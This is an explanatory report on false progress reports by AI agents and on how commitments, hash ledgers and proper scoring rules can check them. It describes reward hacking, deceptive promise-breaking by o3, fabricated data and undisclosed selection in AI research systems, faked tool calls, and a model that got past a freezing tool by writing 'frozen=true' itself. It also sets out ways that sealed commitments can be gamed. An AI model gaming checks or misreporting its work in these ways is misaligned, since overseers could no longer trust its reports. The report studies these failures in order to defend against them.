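However, the question itself may prompt the admission. Greenblatt reports that asking an agent to look for issues can lead it to assume there must be one, and one agent kept asking him where the problem was when none existed. A fair test would ask the same question of agents that had finished the job and count the false confessions. Without that comparison, it is unclear how often an agent that admits to a false report knew it was false and how often it is just agreeing with the user.

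The agent's response also seems to depend on who asks. When an AI reviewer pointed out unfinished work, the agent often made excuses, such as a time limit that did not exist. It was much more responsive when a human user merely hinted at what to do. An honest misreading should not depend on the audience, so this favours gaming. But developers train models to give users' requests special weight, which could produce the same pattern.

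The record can be used to check an agent's admission about what it did, but not about why it did it. When questioned, Opus 4.5 agreed that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. Greenblatt gives this little weight because he doubts that the model has enough insight into its own workings to explain its behavior better than another AI reading the same transcript.

### Do reports change when the reward does?

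If a model's false reports come from gaming rather than error, its behaviour should depend on what it believes its grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested this on versions of o3 saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because describing the grader in the prompt might have led the model to recognise that it was being tested. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The conflict between grader and leadership matters because a model that learns only that its grader rewards honesty may conclude that its developers want honesty too, and be honest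 to please them.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. Højmark and colleagues measured the gap

R(grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty) − R(grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion)

where R is the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. For a version from late in training, the gap was 87% − 9%, or 78 percentage points. For an early version it was 40% − 24%, or 16 points. A second test, in which the model had to falsify regulatory reports to avoid bad consequences, also produced a small gap early and a large one late.

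Misread evidence can't explain a 78-point gap, because both copies faced the same task. Some of the model's reasoning was also openly deceptive. Højmark and colleagues give one transcript as an example. In it, the model recalled that the leadership wanted honesty, worked out that the grader would run tests, and decided to break its promise, writing, "This is explicit deception".

The same method showed that training a model to cheat can make it more responsive to graders in general. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated by editing its tests. Højmark and colleagues gave both this version and the original model beliefs about which coding style a grader preferred, where the choice was harmless. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original and 86 in the cheating version. In a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the shift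 rose only from 2 points to 15.

These results make it plausible that training produces false reports, but they don't show that it produced the ones in OverclaimBench. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of an older model. The tests were short, and they measured broken promises and falsified records, not whether an agent admits that its work is unfinished. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because some models might not respond to a change in what the grader rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* raises one such possibility, an AI that wants to be deployed regardless of reward.

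OpenAI has tried to reduce false reports by changing what it rewards in training. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3. Smyth and colleagues cite it among documented cases of models claiming actions they never took. By their account, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Nobody ran the earlier model on the same reviews, so the training may have helped without solving the problem.

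Guo and colleagues think OpenAI's work against deception probably explains GPT-5's better results, but that work may have helped only in some situations. In their experiments, GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the file to download did not exist, but did not disclose it in 72.5% of cases when the download tool was missing. If they are right about the cause, GPT-5 had learned to admit one kind of failure but not a very similar one.

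### Choosing a check without knowing the cause

For most individual false reports, nobody can say with confidence whether the cause was a mistake, confabulation or gaming. A developer can still choose a check based on what the report claims.

Advance commitments help most when an agent changes the meaning of success after doing the work. Greenblatt's agents relaxed difficult constraints, left required parts for "future work", and kept an experiment that did not follow the instructions by calling it a control. A resolution rule fixed beforehand stops an agent from redefining success, whether it would do so out of habit or on purpose. The rule also catches honest errors about performance, since an engine that is 19% faster fails a test for a 30% speedup even if the agent believed it had met the target.

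An advance commitment about results does little to expose false claims about past actions. A forecast of the engine's speed would not show whether an agent had read 240 proofs or whether Heifer had endorsed a tool. Someone has to check such claims against the record, and that check works equally well whether the agent confabulated or lied.

Asking an agent to confirm that it has kept a commitment is not enough. Greenblatt set up software that would not let an agent stop until it printed a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist. Agents sometimes printed the sentence when it was untrue. A program that inspected the files would not have relied on the agents' own statements.

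If deception is a serious possibility, the log also has to come from software that the agent can't alter. In the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, according to an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR that Smyth and colleagues cite. The checker should start with the log, not the agent's write-up, because Greenblatt found that misleading write-ups sometimes persuaded AI reviewers even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for.

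## What does a commitment made in advance rule out?

An agent that writes its report after the work can choose to mention only its best timing. The database agent can also report either the total time or the average per query, whichever improved more, and it can keep timing until it gets a good result and then stop. It can even choose its hypothesis after seeing the results. If reading records got no faster but writing them did, it can present faster writing as the goal from the start, which psychologists call HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known").

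Even when a figure in an agent's progress report is accurate and matches the work record, it is weaker evidence the more figures the agent could have reported instead. A commitment made in advance fixes the measure, the number of runs, the stopping point and the hypothesis before the agent has any results to choose between.

### Twenty tries at a useless change

Suppose the agent tries twenty changes to the engine, none of which has any effect, and tests each at the 5% level. This means it declares success only if chance alone would produce a result that good no more than 5% of the time. Each useless change then has a 95% chance of failing, as it should. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

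1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

So the agent has a 64% chance of finding a "success" to report. With sixty useless changes the chance is 95%.

A reader who knows about all twenty tests can correct for them. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing each change at 0.25% brings the overall chance of a false success back to just under 5%. But a reader can't make this correction if the report covers only the winning change and omits the number of tests.

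Picking the best of several runs also exaggerates the size of an improvement. Suppose the agent times one useless change twenty times, and the measured improvement varies from run to run in a bell curve around zero. The expected value of the best run, in standard deviations above the mean, is

∫ x · 20 φ(x) Φ(x)^19 dx ≈ 1.87

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance that a run falls below x. In words, one run lands at x, the other nineteen fall below it, and any of the twenty could be the winner. If the standard deviation is 3 percentage points, the agent can expect to report a 5.6% speedup from a change that does nothing. The first few tries do most of the damage, since the best of five runs already lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean and the best of a hundred only 2.5. An honest use of the same twenty runs would be to average them. The average would have a standard error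 of about 0.7 points, which is precise enough to show that a 5.6% speedup isn't real.

Choosing when to stop can also produce false positives, even in a single experiment. If the agent tests its accumulated timings at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first success, a useless change will pass about 14% of the time. With twenty tests, it will pass about 25% of the time.

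The agent can still try all twenty changes if it reports every result or retests the best change on fresh runs, where a useless change will average zero improvement however well it did before.

*Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading rule that was selected for its strong results and then did much worse on new data. In Zhang's system, a language model proposes trading rules and a separate program tests them on past prices. The program divides the prices into a discovery period, a validation period and a holdout that it can open only once. In one campaign, the model's thirteenth run produced a rule for selling a type of option on Mondays and Tuesdays. Its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much returns vary, was 2.94 in discovery and 3.34 in validation, but only 0.26 on the holdout. The rule still made a little money and passed eight of the nine holdout conditions, but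 Zhang had required all nine, so he rejected it. Selection probably explains much of the fall, though the market may also have changed, and the holdout had only 72 trades.

### What AI research systems leave out

Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2 are open-source systems that run experiments on a research task and write a paper about the results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether the two systems report selectively. The researchers invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that it could not have been in the underlying models' training data.

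Machine-learning researchers normally use validation data to choose between candidate methods and keep test data for one final measurement of the chosen method. Both systems instead give the step that picks a candidate access to the test scores. To find out whether this affected the choice, Luo and colleagues took five candidates from each of 20 projects, ranked so that the best in training and validation was also the best on the test. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that chose by validation would still have chosen the same candidate.

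| Candidate chosen | Test scores as recorded | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2: best in validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2: worst in validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 trials. AI Scientist v2 strongly favored whatever had done well on the test, and Agent Laboratory did so less strongly. The experiment altered scores to separate the two influences, so it shows how the systems choose but not how much their published scores were inflated.

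Both systems also sometimes replaced the data they were given with a small sample of it or a dataset they had made up. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so an honest method could score at most about 80% or 70%. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had replaced the data in five runs, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs, and neither paper disclosed it.

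NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Shah told a conference the agents had fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected. The preprint supports the narrower claim that the systems ran real experiments on invented or reduced data and didn't disclose this in the papers they wrote. Luo and colleagues found no case of a system training on the test data, and no sign that either system picked the more flattering of two measures. But the choice of measure was often arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only one particular measure in all 20 runs when the instructions listed it first, but usually reported both when the other was listed first.

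These systems date from 2025 and ran on models that newer ones have since surpassed. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that a later assessment found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers. Integrity defects are a wider category than selective reporting, so the figure suggests only that the general problem persists in newer agents.

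A careful reader of the finished paper is unlikely to catch any of this. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to tell papers with post-hoc selection from papers without it. Given only the paper, the model caught 32% of those with selection and wrongly flagged 25% of those without, which is little better than guessing. When it also had the logs and code, it caught 67% and wrongly flagged 27%, so the record of every run helps a great deal, though the model still missed a third of the papers with selection.

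Sometimes the person asking wants a flattering answer. Meta's staff use an agent to analyse A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to different users. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that in a number of sessions the agent suggested dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked whether their change had a significant effect in any seven-day period. A four-week test contains 22 such periods, and the agent can check them all in seconds. This once took an analyst hours, which discouraged people from asking. Daley and colleagues don't say how many sessions were affected. Meta now audits completed sessions for this kind of search. Staff may look anywhere while they debug, but they should base a decision to launch on measures, success criteria and a duration that they fixed before the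 test began.

### Preregistration among human researchers

Experiments on AI agents are unusually open to this sort of search, according to *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*. They are cheap to run, and the researcher can vary the model, the prompt wording, the settings and the rule for discarding odd answers. A psychologist also has many defensible ways to run and analyse a study, but recruiting more people is slow and expensive. Machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but the test set and the measure are fixed.

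The paper shows how far this can go by testing language models for anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number mentioned beforehand, in 2,430 versions of the experiment. The measured effect ranges from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could choose versions in which three different models all showed human-like anchoring and present the agreement as a check on the finding. The exercise shows what searching through versions could produce, but does not measure how many researchers do this.

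The proposed remedy is a registration that covers the pilot work as well as the main study. Researchers list how many prompts and models they tried during development, because someone who tried fifteen prompts may have kept the one that gave the expected answer. They also label each analysis as either confirmatory (testing a stated hypothesis) or exploratory. The same reasoning applies when an agent runs the experiments, because it can try new configurations even faster than its user can.

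Medicine and psychology have used preregistration long enough to show some effects. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had begun to register their trials on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov, only 2 (8%) did. Other things also changed between the two periods. Standard care improved, so a new treatment had more to beat, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

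Before anyone collects data for a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study's plan and agrees to publish the results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers from the same period. They found that 96% of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, against 44% of the Registered Reports. Many of the Registered Reports were attempts to repeat earlier studies, which researchers may undertake because they doubt the original. Without those attempts, the figure for Registered Reports was still only 50%. The format both stops authors from changing the analysis and guarantees that disappointing results are published, and the comparison can't separate these two effects.

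Registration alone doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes. *COMPare* (Goldacre et al., 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registrations or protocols. In 58 of them, the discrepancies were serious enough for the team to write to the journal. On average, the papers reported 76% of the primary outcomes correctly, and each added about five outcomes without declaring them as new. Reviewers and editors had access to the plans, but evidently few had compared them with the papers. A program can make that comparison for an agent's work every time with almost no effort, provided the agent's original plan hasn't been changed.

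### Sealing a prediction

Giving the forecast to a third party in plain text is often enough. Secrecy matters when a reader could use the forecast, for example a second agent that is supposed to make its own forecast independently.

To commit to a forecast without showing it, the agent writes its message m, say "80%", and generates a long random value r. It joins the two and publishes

c = H(r ‖ m)

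where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints are 256 bits long. After the result is known, the agent reveals r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. To switch to a different forecast, it would need another pair with the same hash. The best known general method of finding two inputs that match under SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts, far more than anybody can make.

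The agent includes the random value because a forecast has few possible values. If the agent hashed only "80%", anyone with the hash could try all 101 whole percentages and see which one matched. A yes-or-no prediction would take at most two attempts. With a random 256-bit value in front of the forecast, they would have to guess that value too.

The rules also have to fix the length of r, or the agent could move the boundary between r and m. For example, if r ended in "8" and m was "0%", the joined text would end in "80%", and the agent could later claim to have forecast either 0% or 80%.

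The company can use the same method to commit to its hidden queries. Before the work starts, it publishes a hash of the queries combined with a random value. The agent learns nothing about the queries from the hash. Afterwards the company reveals them, and the agent's developer can confirm that nobody replaced them with harder ones.

Long projects produce many commitments, and the order matters. A hash-chained ledger keeps them in sequence by putting the hash of each entry into the next one:

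h(k) = H(h(k−1) ‖ entry k)

If somebody edits entry 7, its hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 8. Zhang's system uses a chain like this and stops a campaign if anyone has edited, removed or reordered an entry.

The chain protects only against people who can't rewrite all of it. The owner of the ledger can edit entry 7 and recompute every later hash in less than a second, or delete the last few entries. So someone other than the owner has to hold a recent hash. A timestamping service can sign the hash together with the time, or the owner can publish it where other people keep copies. The countersignature that Ning and colleagues require for their certificates serves a similar purpose.

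An outside timestamp shows that the forecast existed by a certain time, but not that the result was still unknown. An agent that had already timed its engine in private could seal a forecast it knew to be right and then run the timing again in public. The company should therefore draw the hidden queries after the agent has sealed its forecast, or use next month's real traffic. Zhang's system can register campaigns before their data exist, so the results can't already be known.

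### Committing to both answers

Suppose the agent must predict whether its engine will be at least 30% faster. It seals "yes" in one commitment and "no" in another, and gets both timestamped. When the result arrives, it opens the correct one and never mentions the other. The prediction is worthless, even though the hash matches and the timestamp is real, because the agent could have done the same with either result.

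An agent could fake a whole track record the same way. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, so an agent that committed to a hash of every set could reveal only the correct one at the end. Generating the hashes would take a fraction of a second.

A register prevents this only if it is complete. Somebody other than the agent should number the questions and accept only one entry for each. The agent must open every entry by a deadline, and any entry it leaves sealed should get the worst possible score, even if the agent says it has lost the random value. The register also has to record which agents share an operator. Otherwise an operator can have one copy answer "yes" and another "no", then publicise whichever was right.

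Experiments need the same treatment as forecasts. Registering twenty runs and reporting one does not reduce the 64% unless the reader can see the other nineteen. For this reason, Zhang's ledger records every proposal, rejection, crash and result. The program also rejects proposals that only change one number in an earlier idea, so that a budget of 50 trials covers 50 distinct ideas. The language model can't run its own tests. It can only submit a short description of a rule, which the program interprets and tests.

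Most agents have much more freedom than that. A coding agent with a command line and a copy of the data could try a hundred variants in a scratch folder and register the best as its first attempt, and the register would look complete. To guard against this, the software around the agent has to record what the agent runs, or the final test has to use data the agent has never had.

### Freezing what counts as an answer

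The commitment has to include the resolution rule along with the forecast, preferably as the program that will apply it. A written rule can leave a case open, such as a query that crashes, while a program has to do something when that happens. The program's hash also shows that nobody changed it after seeing the result.

Zhang's ledger stores the SHA-256 hashes of a registered campaign's specification and of the code that will compute its verdict. The program writes a receipt before it reads the holdout, so the holdout counts as used even if the program then crashes. This prevents anyone from blaming a crash for a bad result and trying again. Zhang kept to the rules in some close cases. One version of an option-selling strategy was recorded as a failure even though it met seven of eight conditions and missed the last by 0.0135% of the spread's width.

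A hash lets someone check a text but not recover it. When Zhang went to open the holdout for the Monday and Tuesday rule, the frozen specification was gone because the system had written it to a temporary folder. He rebuilt the specification and checked that it reproduced the earlier discovery result to six decimal places before he opened the holdout. The system now stores the specification with the ledger.

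AFS, a platform for long scientific projects, freezes what would count as an answer to each research question before the work begins. Its software won't start an experiment without a frozen preregistration, and it compares the experiment's settings with the registered ones item by item. The developers say they built it this way because instructions in a prompt failed. *Research-Native by Construction* (IdeaHorizon Team, 2026) describes a case in which the freezing tool rejected a model's request. The model then saved the document again with a field that read "frozen=true" and explained the workaround in the record. The model could write that field itself, but a checker that looked for a hash issued by the freezing tool would have found none.

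In another case, a commitment was properly made but had no value. The platform required a numerical threshold at which a hypothesis would count as refuted. The topic was historical and offered nothing to measure, so the model made up a threshold. A gap of 30 years would weaken the claim, and a gap of 20 years would refute it. AFS now requires a source for each threshold, and if the model can't give a source, it must state the condition in words instead. These cases come from the developers' own account of 35 projects. *Research-Native by Construction* reports no benchmark, so nobody can say yet how often the stricter version fails.

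Even a sensible rule can miss something. One of Zhang's strategies passed every validation condition, but 56% of its profit came from the market going up, which would have made almost any bet in that direction profitable. The commitment had worked, in that nobody had altered the conditions, but they didn't include a check for a rising market. Zhang added one to the requirements for later strategies of this kind.

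### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that a text hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the text is true. Jixiang Luo (2026) makes this distinction in *XScientist*, which describes a system that stores every hypothesis, attempt, result and claim of a research project under its own hash. Luo took records of 20 real computations and damaged copies of each in six ways, for example by altering the code or a reported figure. The system rejected all 120 damaged copies and accepted the 20 intact ones.

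Plain Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files, did just as well as XScientist, and so did a single SHA-256 check of the whole folder. XScientist's main benefit was that it could identify which relation or figure was wrong, while the others only listed changed files. But Git and the folder check had an advantage because they compared each copy with an intact one kept elsewhere, while XScientist relied on hashes stored inside the package it was checking.

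That difference matters when the person running the system is under suspicion. In Jixiang Luo's adversary model, an operator who controls the source code, the data, the records and the settings that decide whom to trust can build a consistent false history. Suppose such an operator sees that the new database engine is 19% faster. They can write a forecast of "between 15% and 20%", set the clock back, and rebuild the chain from that point so that every hash matches. An outside verifier can prevent this by signing the exact text of the forecast when it is made. However, the signature can't fix a badly designed test or guarantee that the verifier isn't working with the operator. XScientist also can't recover events that nobody recorded, and Luo says that the timestamps in its records don't establish that a registration came before the experiment.

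Researchers can at least say exactly how strong each of their commitments was. *Inside the Trap* (Valse and Jannesari, 2026) studies servers that run language models for agents. A burst of new work can push saved conversation text out of a server's cache, and the server may then stay slow long after the burst ends. The researchers registered many of their tests and used two labels for them. They called a test "pre-registered" if they had filled in the registration and uploaded it to GitHub before submitting the jobs, and only "registered" if they had saved the registration on their own system first and uploaded it later.

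One registration reached GitHub after two of its jobs had started, so that test got the weaker label. Part of the test also reused random seeds from their exploratory runs. Neither label means that a prediction was made without knowledge of the results. Their theory matches 57 runs in which a server got stuck, but they describe this comparison as retrospective. For four later runs, they set five scores in advance without seeing the outcomes, and the theory met four. They also report the registered tests that failed. For instance, a temporary slowdown in the agents' tools trapped the server in one run out of three, but their rule required two.

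These labels let a reader give the five advance scores more weight than the 57 matches, although the larger number looks more impressive. The reader still has to trust Valse and Jannesari to some extent, because they did not use a third-party registry and the upload times come from a private repository log that they exported themselves.

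## How is a committed prediction scored automatically?

The database agent's resolution rule already sets the measure, the threshold and the deadline. For a program to apply it, the rule must also specify the state of the test machine and what happens if that machine fails. The full rule appears below, next to wording that would be too loose.

| Point to settle | Too loose | Precise enough for a program |
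|---|---|---|
| Measure | Faster | Median total time of ten runs, new engine against old |
| Workload | Typical queries | 500 hidden queries, drawn after the agent seals its forecast |
| Hardware | A standard server | One named machine with no other jobs, both engines starting from an empty cache |
| Threshold | About 30% | New median at most 0.70 of the old, before rounding |
| Deadline | By this afternoon | The last version delivered within six hours |
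| Engine crashes or gives a wrong result | Not mentioned | "No" |
| Test machine fails | Not mentioned | Repeat within two days, otherwise annul |

Annulling a question means dropping it without scoring it. A broken engine counts as "no" because it is the agent's failure, but a power cut isn't, so the question is annulled. A program can usually distinguish the two by running the old engine straight after a crash. If the old engine also fails, the machine is probably at fault.

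Annulments should be rare when an agent forecasts its own work. *Foresight Arena* leaves out any market that hasn't resolved by the time of scoring, which does no harm as long as the competing agents can't delay a market's resolution. But an agent with access to the test machine might be able to spoil a test it expects to fail, to get its prediction annulled.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

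The rule that gave the database agent 0.64 for its failed 80% forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Suppose the agent's true chance of success is p and it states q. With probability p it succeeds and scores (1 − q)², and otherwise it scores q². Its expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term comes from chance, and the agent can't reduce it by changing its forecast. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q = p. Since lower scores are better, the agent does best on average by stating the true probability, or its best estimate of it. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only an honest forecast achieves the best expected score.

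Overconfidence can make the score much worse. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that agents with a 22% success rate predicted a 77% chance of success on average. An agent that stated 77% every time would have an expected score of 0.474, against 0.172 for one that stated 22%. The difference is exactly (0.77 − 0.22)², or 0.3025. Even stating 50% every time, which favors neither outcome, would score better than 77%, at 0.25.

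Some scoring rules look reasonable but don't reward honesty. Suppose the company used the plain distance between forecast and outcome as the penalty, without squaring it. An agent with a 22% chance of success would expect a penalty of 0.34 if it forecast 22%, but only 0.22 if it forecast 0%. The rule would push forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. In the version where lower is better, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The database agent gave "no" a probability of 0.2, so it scores −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the outcome had been "yes", it would have scored about 0.22.

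The two rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. An agent that states 99% and fails has a Brier score of 0.98, and one that states 99.99% and fails scores only slightly worse. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. An agent that states 100% and fails has an infinite logarithmic score, so its average stays infinite regardless of later results.

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers of FluSight, a US flu-forecasting competition, capped the logarithmic score's penalty at 10. The capped rule is no longer proper, because a forecaster who thinks an outcome extremely unlikely can gain slightly by calling it impossible. A simpler way to avoid infinite penalties is to accept only forecasts between 1% and 99%. Bracher and colleagues suggest that the logarithmic score may be the better choice when a single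 misguided forecast would do serious harm. For routine engineering work the Brier score is more practical, because one bad forecast can't outweigh a hundred good ones.

### Scoring a range

A yes-or-no verdict discards information. An engine that is 29% faster and one that is 5% slower both get a "no". The agent could instead give a range that it expects to contain the result with 80% probability. If the range runs from l to u and the result is y, its *interval score* is

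(u − l) + 10 × (l − y) if y is below l
(u − l) if y is inside the range
(u − l) + 10 × (y − u) if y is above u

The score is the width of the predicted range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower is better. Suppose the agent had predicted a speedup of between 25% and 40%. The result was 19%, so the width is 15 points, the miss is 6, and the score is 75. A wider range of 10% to 45% would have contained the result and scored 35. A range of 15% to 25% would have scored 10, and a narrow range of 30% to 32% would have missed by 11 points and scored 112.

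Because the multiplier is ten, an agent gets its best expected score by giving an 80% range. Lowering the bottom of the range by one point always adds one point to the penalty for width, and it removes ten points from the penalty for missing whenever the result falls below the range. Lowering it therefore helps only if the chance of such a result is more than 10%. The same holds at the top, so the best range leaves a 10% chance on each side. For a 90% range, the multiplier would be twenty.

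A broken engine has no meaningful speed, so the rule for a range has to handle failure differently. The rule could count a broken engine as a speedup of zero. Or the company could ask for separate forecasts of the probability that the engine passes the correctness checks and of its speed if it passes.

The company could also just count how many ranges contain the result, but an agent could reach exactly 80% without any skill by making eight of every ten ranges extremely wide and the other two extremely narrow. Bracher and colleagues compared two flu models whose ranges were about equally wide. The first model's 80% ranges contained 88% of the results, and the second's contained all of them. The second model was further from the nominal 80% but scored better on a version of the rule that combines the median with eleven ranges.

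Interval scores are also in the units of whatever the agent predicted, so averaging points of speedup with megabytes of memory would be meaningless. Even when all the scores share a unit, the jobs with the most variable results can dominate the average.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. *Discrimination* is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures. It is commonly measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

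A forecaster can have either ability without the other. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks and succeeds at 22.

| What the forecaster states | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 22% for every task | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| 77% for every task | 0.474 | 0.50 |
| 60% for 30 tasks, of which 18 succeed, and 6% for the other 70, of which 4 succeed | 0.110 | 0.83 |
| 90% for every success and 80% for every failure | 0.501 | 1.00 |

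The forecaster that always gives the base rate of 22% is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help a manager who has time to review 30 of the 100 results decide which to pick. The forecaster in the last row has the worst Brier score but the most useful forecasts, because once the company notices the pattern, it can treat anything above 85% as a success instead of taking the stated probabilities literally. The forecaster that always gives 77% can't be made useful this way, because adjusting its numbers to match past results would only make it always give 22%.

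The Brier score mixes the two abilities, but a program can separate them by sorting forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. If bin k holds n_k of the N forecasts, with an average forecast of f_k and a success rate of o_k, and ō is the overall success rate, then (apart from a small error due to the binning)

Brier = (1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination and is subtracted, so more discrimination improves the score. The last is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the base rate.

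*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports these terms for several models on 1,499 questions about world events, about 29% of which resolved "yes". Always predicting 29% would have scored 0.207. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, with a calibration error of 0.013 and a discrimination term of 0.085, so nearly all of its advantage over the base rate came from telling likely events from unlikely ones. GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but GPT-5 discriminated better and had the better overall score.

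The base-rate term also makes it unfair to compare raw scores from different sets of tasks. An agent that always predicts the average success rate scores about 0.05 on jobs that succeed 95% of the time, but 0.25 on jobs that succeed half the time. Forecasters sometimes correct for this with a skill score, which divides the improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from dishonesty shrinks as the number of forecasts grows. Subtracting the reference forecast's score instead avoids this problem, provided the reference is fixed in advance. For the database agent, a sensible reference would be its success rate on earlier jobs of the same kind.

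### How many predictions does it take?

Suppose an agent gives honest 80% ranges for 20 unrelated jobs. On average, 16 of the ranges will contain the result, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2), or about 1.8. An honest agent will get 13 to 19 hits about 96% of the time. But an agent whose "80%" ranges contain only 60% of results will still get 13 or more hits about 42% of the time, so 20 ranges are often too few to distinguish the two. With 100 ranges, the agents would average 80 and 60 hits, with standard deviations of 4 and about 5, and a company could easily tell them apart.

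The number of yes-or-no forecasts needed depends on how far apart two forecasters are. If one states q and the other r for an event whose true probability is p, the difference between their Brier scores has variance 4p(1 − p)(q − r)². *Foresight Arena* uses this to work out how many forecasts would reveal a true average difference of d, with an 80% chance of detecting it in a one-sided test at the 5% level:

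n ≈ 6.2 × 4p(1 − p)(q − r)² / d²

If an agent's forecasts typically differ from the market's by 15 percentage points on evenly balanced questions, detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about 1,400. Distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says 70% from one who says 60% takes about 520 forecasts.

Gross overconfidence takes far fewer tasks to detect. If the correct probability is 22%, the same formula gives about 15 tasks to distinguish an agent that always says 77% from one that always says 22%, though the formula is only approximate for so small a sample. A company could therefore learn within a few weeks that its agent's forecasts are badly inflated, but would need years of ordinary use to rank two decent forecasters.

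These figures assume the outcomes are independent. Twenty forecasts about the same database engine tend to be right or wrong together, so they may carry little more information than two or three forecasts about different projects.

### When a model has to find the answer

A program can score a prediction about an engine's speed by timing the engine, which requires no judgment. Other predictions, such as whether a project's maintainers will accept the agent's fix by the end of the month, may need a language model to look up what happened.

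The best evidence on how reliable this is comes from questions about world events. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had agents with web access write 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts. Other agents then rated each question, and only those with the top grade for quality, lack of ambiguity, and the likelihood that an agent could resolve them automatically were kept. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine. Months later, three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on the 131 where they disagreed.

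An estimated 96% of the questions were sound and 95% of the resolutions were correct, based on 100 questions that one expert resolved by hand. The expert annulled three of them. The automatic resolver made four errors. It gave two wrong answers and answered two questions that it should have annulled. With a sample this small, the share of questions needing annulment could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, and the resolver's error rate from 2% to 10%. Outside forecasters rejected 12 (8%) of a separate set of 149 questions as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so 96% may be a little high. For comparison, Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, has annulled about 8% of its questions.

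Automatic resolution is still attractive because the expert needed 13 minutes per question. At that rate, resolving the full set by hand would take about 325 hours.

Agents tended to err when they had to fill in a search form to use a database, or to show that some obscure event had not happened. For example, the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list, because finding no news of the additions didn't show that there had been none. Gemini also tended to accept search results at face value, and would not have annulled any questions on its own. An agent's claim about its own work, such as "no user will report a bug", would be hard to check for the same reason that obscure events are. An engineer could avoid this difficulty by naming one bug tracker and having a program count the entries.

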